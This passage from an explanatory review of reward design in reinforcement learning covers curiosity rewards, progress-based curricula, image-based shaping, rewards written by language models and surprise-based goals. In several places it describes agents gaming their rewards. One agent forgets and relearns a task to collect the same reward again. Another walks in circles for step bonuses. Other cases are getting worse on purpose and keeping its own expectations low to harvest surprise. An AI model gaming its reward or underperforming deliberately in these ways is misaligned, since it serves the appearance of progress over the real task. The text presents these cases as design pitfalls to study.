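When Hou and colleagues added noise, the learning-progress method's performance fell the least, but four other methods explored more without noise. Learning progress's lead over the disagreement method in the noisy version could easily be chance, because its results had a standard deviation of 14.6 over five runs. However, the disagreement method requires training several models.

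In a three-room maze with 2,176 positions, an agent rewarded for learning progress reached 1,434 positions when one wall showed noise and 1,340 when an action triggered the noise, in both cases more than with any other method. Without noise, it reached about 1,270, about the same as with the best other method. On Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards, it scored within 20 million steps, while random network distillation (RND) needed 50 million.

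### Forgetting and relearning

An agent can earn reward for the same progress twice if it forgets in between. *Task Scheduling & Forgetting in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that practised a crossing task until it succeeded 80 percent of the time, then practised on an empty grid until its success at the crossing fell to 10 percent or less. Over repeated cycles, it reliably forgot and relearned the crossing. If it were rewarded for gains in its success rate, it would earn about 0.7 per cycle, even though it would end each cycle with about the same success rate it started with.

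Subtracting the losses from forgetting would cancel these gains, but curiosity rewards usually measure error only where the agent is now, and forgetting happens while it is somewhere else. Suppose the first visit to a place reduces the error there from 5 to 0, which earns the agent a reward of 5. A second visit earns nothing if the learning lasts, but earns another 5 if the model forgets between visits and the error returns to 5. The critic-based reward has the same problem, although Bhaskara and Wang derived it from an objective that counts changes in error on everything the agent has seen. Rewarding relearning does at least encourage the agent to return to what it has forgotten.

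Progress can also guide training without serving as a reward. In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to obtain 107 items in Minecraft and used its progress to choose which item to practise. The level of success is a poor guide to what the agent can still learn. If only a fifth of games start in a jungle, even a perfect player can collect jungle planks in only 20 percent of games. A rule that selects tasks of intermediate difficulty could keep choosing this task forever, while a rule based on progress drops it once success stops rising.

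Suppose the agent's true success rate is near 50 percent and each measurement uses 200 attempts. The difference between two measurements then has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If success rises by 1 point between successive measurements, the difference between neighbours is mostly noise, but the expected rise between measurements ten apart is 10 points, twice the standard error. A much longer gap would miss recent changes. Kanitscheider and colleagues balanced these two problems by comparing a fast and a slow running average.

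When Kanitscheider and colleagues selected tasks only by improvement, the agent repeatedly forgot and rediscovered many items. It got little practice on tasks it was getting worse at, so it forgot them further. Selecting tasks by the size of the change in performance, up or down, prevented this. The agent learned to obtain 82 items at least 5 percent of the time, compared with 17 when it practised all items equally and received no exploration bonus. Kanitscheider and colleagues show only one run per method, because a run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors and they found little variation between runs.

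If the reward counted drops in the success rate as positive, the agent could earn it by getting worse on purpose. That risk doesn't arise here because the agent isn't rewarded for changes in its success rate.

### Progress judged from images

For a physical task such as opening a door, the designer knows the goal but may have no formula for how close the robot is to it. Müller and Kudenko used a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, to supply one. The model receives a written goal and two camera images and selects the image closer to the goal. A second network learns from many such comparisons to give each image a score, which serves as the potential in potential-based shaping.

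The tests used seven simulated tasks with a robot arm. The unshaped agent received a reward only while the object was in its goal position, so in many runs it never received any reward. A third agent received the score itself as an additional reward at every step. The table shows how often the comparisons were correct and how the two shaped agents performed. Always choosing the same image would be correct in 49.5 percent of comparisons.

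| Task | Correct comparisons | Score used as a potential | Score added directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave | 75.3% | Better than unshaped | Similar gain |
| Stove burner | 70.2% | Better than unshaped | Interfered with learning |
| Light switch | 60.4% | Better than unshaped | Interfered with learning |
| Button | 59.4% | Better than unshaped | Interfered with learning |
| Window | 54.7% | Better than unshaped | Similar gain |
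| Door | 48.5% | Slightly better than unshaped | Worse than unshaped |
| Drawer | 47.7% | Slightly better than unshaped | Worse than unshaped |

Accuracy alone doesn't explain when direct rewards fail, since they helped on the window task, where the model was 55 percent accurate, and hurt on the burner task, where it was 70 percent accurate. The kind of mistake the model makes probably matters more than the number of mistakes. If it overrates one wrong position, using its output directly gives the robot a reward for every step it stays there, while using it as a potential does not.

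On the button, window, door and drawer tasks, the model chose the second image at least 80 percent of the time. The images came in random order, so this bias favoured neither image on average and mainly made the scores more alike.

Müller and Kudenko also replaced the model with exact measurements of distance and reversed a fixed share of the answers. On the door task, the agent learned faster than it did without shaping once 60 percent of the answers were correct. With fewer than half correct, it tended to learn more slowly at first. Even when every answer was wrong, it eventually learned to open the door and overtook the unshaped agent. They suggest that the misleading reward still made the robot explore more, which the shaping theorem doesn't guarantee.

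### Rewards written by language models

In the key-and-door task of Wang and colleagues, one reward program written by a language model gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded only about 5 percent of the time. With their discount factor of 0.99, walking forward forever has a total discounted reward of 0.02/0.01 = 2, while the goal is worth 1, so the agent has little reason to finish.

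The table shows success rates on this task and on a harder one in a corridor, averaged over ten runs.

| Added reward | Key and door | Corridor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| RND | 0.1% | 10.4% |
| Written in one attempt | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Written, then revised up to three times | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Written by people | 100.0% | 29.2% |

Much of the gain from revising came from adding a list of common mistakes, including bonuses that accumulate, to the prompt. When the language model was given only the success rate and average reward, its revised programs reached 68.6 and 11.5 percent. When it was also given the list, they reached 87.6 and 70.7 percent. Automatic warnings about the particular program accounted for the rest of the gain, but that difference could be due to chance. When Wang and colleagues gave the model the list before its first attempt in a separate test, revision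 had no statistically clear advantage in any of six comparisons.

One of the automatic warnings appeared when the agent earned a lot of reward but rarely succeeded. An agent still learning the early stages of a task can look just like one that is collecting bonuses forever. Removing the warning raised success in the corridor from 71 to 100 percent, although only over three runs.

For simulated robot arms, the prompts encouraged bonuses for moving closer to the target. Programs written in one attempt raised the success rate from 65 to 77 percent on a two-joint arm, but only from 6.5 to 7.5 percent on a seven-joint arm.

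A reward for partial progress may also be useful only early in training. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RHYVE*, trained a simulated arm on a cabinet task with two rewards, one for early progress and one tied more closely to the task itself. Using only the second gave an average peak success score of 0.215 and a final score of 0.022. Starting with the first and switching to the second after a short warm-up raised these to 0.389 and 0.163. With a warm-up twice as long, they were 0.233 and 0.089.

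Wu and colleagues also tried to smooth the switch with potential-based shaping, using the agent's value estimates from the warm-up as the potential, but the final score was only 0.036. They warn that such estimates can be outdated or noisy.

### Doing better than expected

An agent can also compare its reward with what it expected. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes that agents choose their goals by expected prediction error, which is the discounted sum of these surprises:

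surprise = reward + g × expected value of new state − expected value of old state

Here g is the discount factor. The last two terms are potential-based shaping, with the agent's own expectations as the potential. If the expectations stay fixed, the surprises add up to the true value of pursuing the goal minus its expected value at the start. Using the surprises as the reward therefore doesn't change the best way to pursue a given goal, but it can change the choice between goals.

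Suppose goal A is worth 0.9 and the agent expects 0.9, while goal B is worth 0.5 and the agent expects 0.2. An agent that maximises value always chooses A, but one that maximises positive surprise chooses B, because B is worth 0.3 more than expected and A is worth exactly what was expected. Once the agent has learned what B is worth, B no longer surprises it, and it looks for a new goal. Gershman argues that this makes an agent keep learning, because goals that are too easy or too hard bring no positive surprise.

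The same preference can lead to worse choices. Gershman cites experiments in which people preferred rising payments to sequences with a higher total. In a 1974 experiment by Kendall, pigeons chose between an option that always delivered food and one that delivered it half the time, with a coloured light signalling the outcome. They preferred the second, which gave them half as much food. The theory can explain this if the pigeons underestimated the reward that the light signalled.

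Expectations that are too high have the opposite effect. If an agent expects 10 and the truth is 6, finding out brings a surprise of −4, so the agent has a reason to put it off. Gershman connects this with people at risk of Huntington's disease, who tend to underestimate their risk and avoid genetic testing.

An agent that could control its own expectations might also keep them low, like the tutoring program that set a harder first test. If it never raised its expectation of B above 0.2, it would gain 0.3 on every attempt. Gershman argues that slowing down learning in this way would reduce the value the agent obtains, and suggests a reward that combines value with surprise:

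combined reward = true value − (1 − α) × expected value

With α at 0.2, the agent first chooses B, which gives it a reward of 0.34, over A, which gives 0.18. Once it learns what B is worth, the reward from B falls to 0.10 and the agent returns to A. But if it kept its expectation of B at 0.2, it would still earn 0.34 from B each time. The incentive to keep its expectation low weakens as α rises, and disappears only when α is 1 and the agent no longer compares its reward with its expectations.
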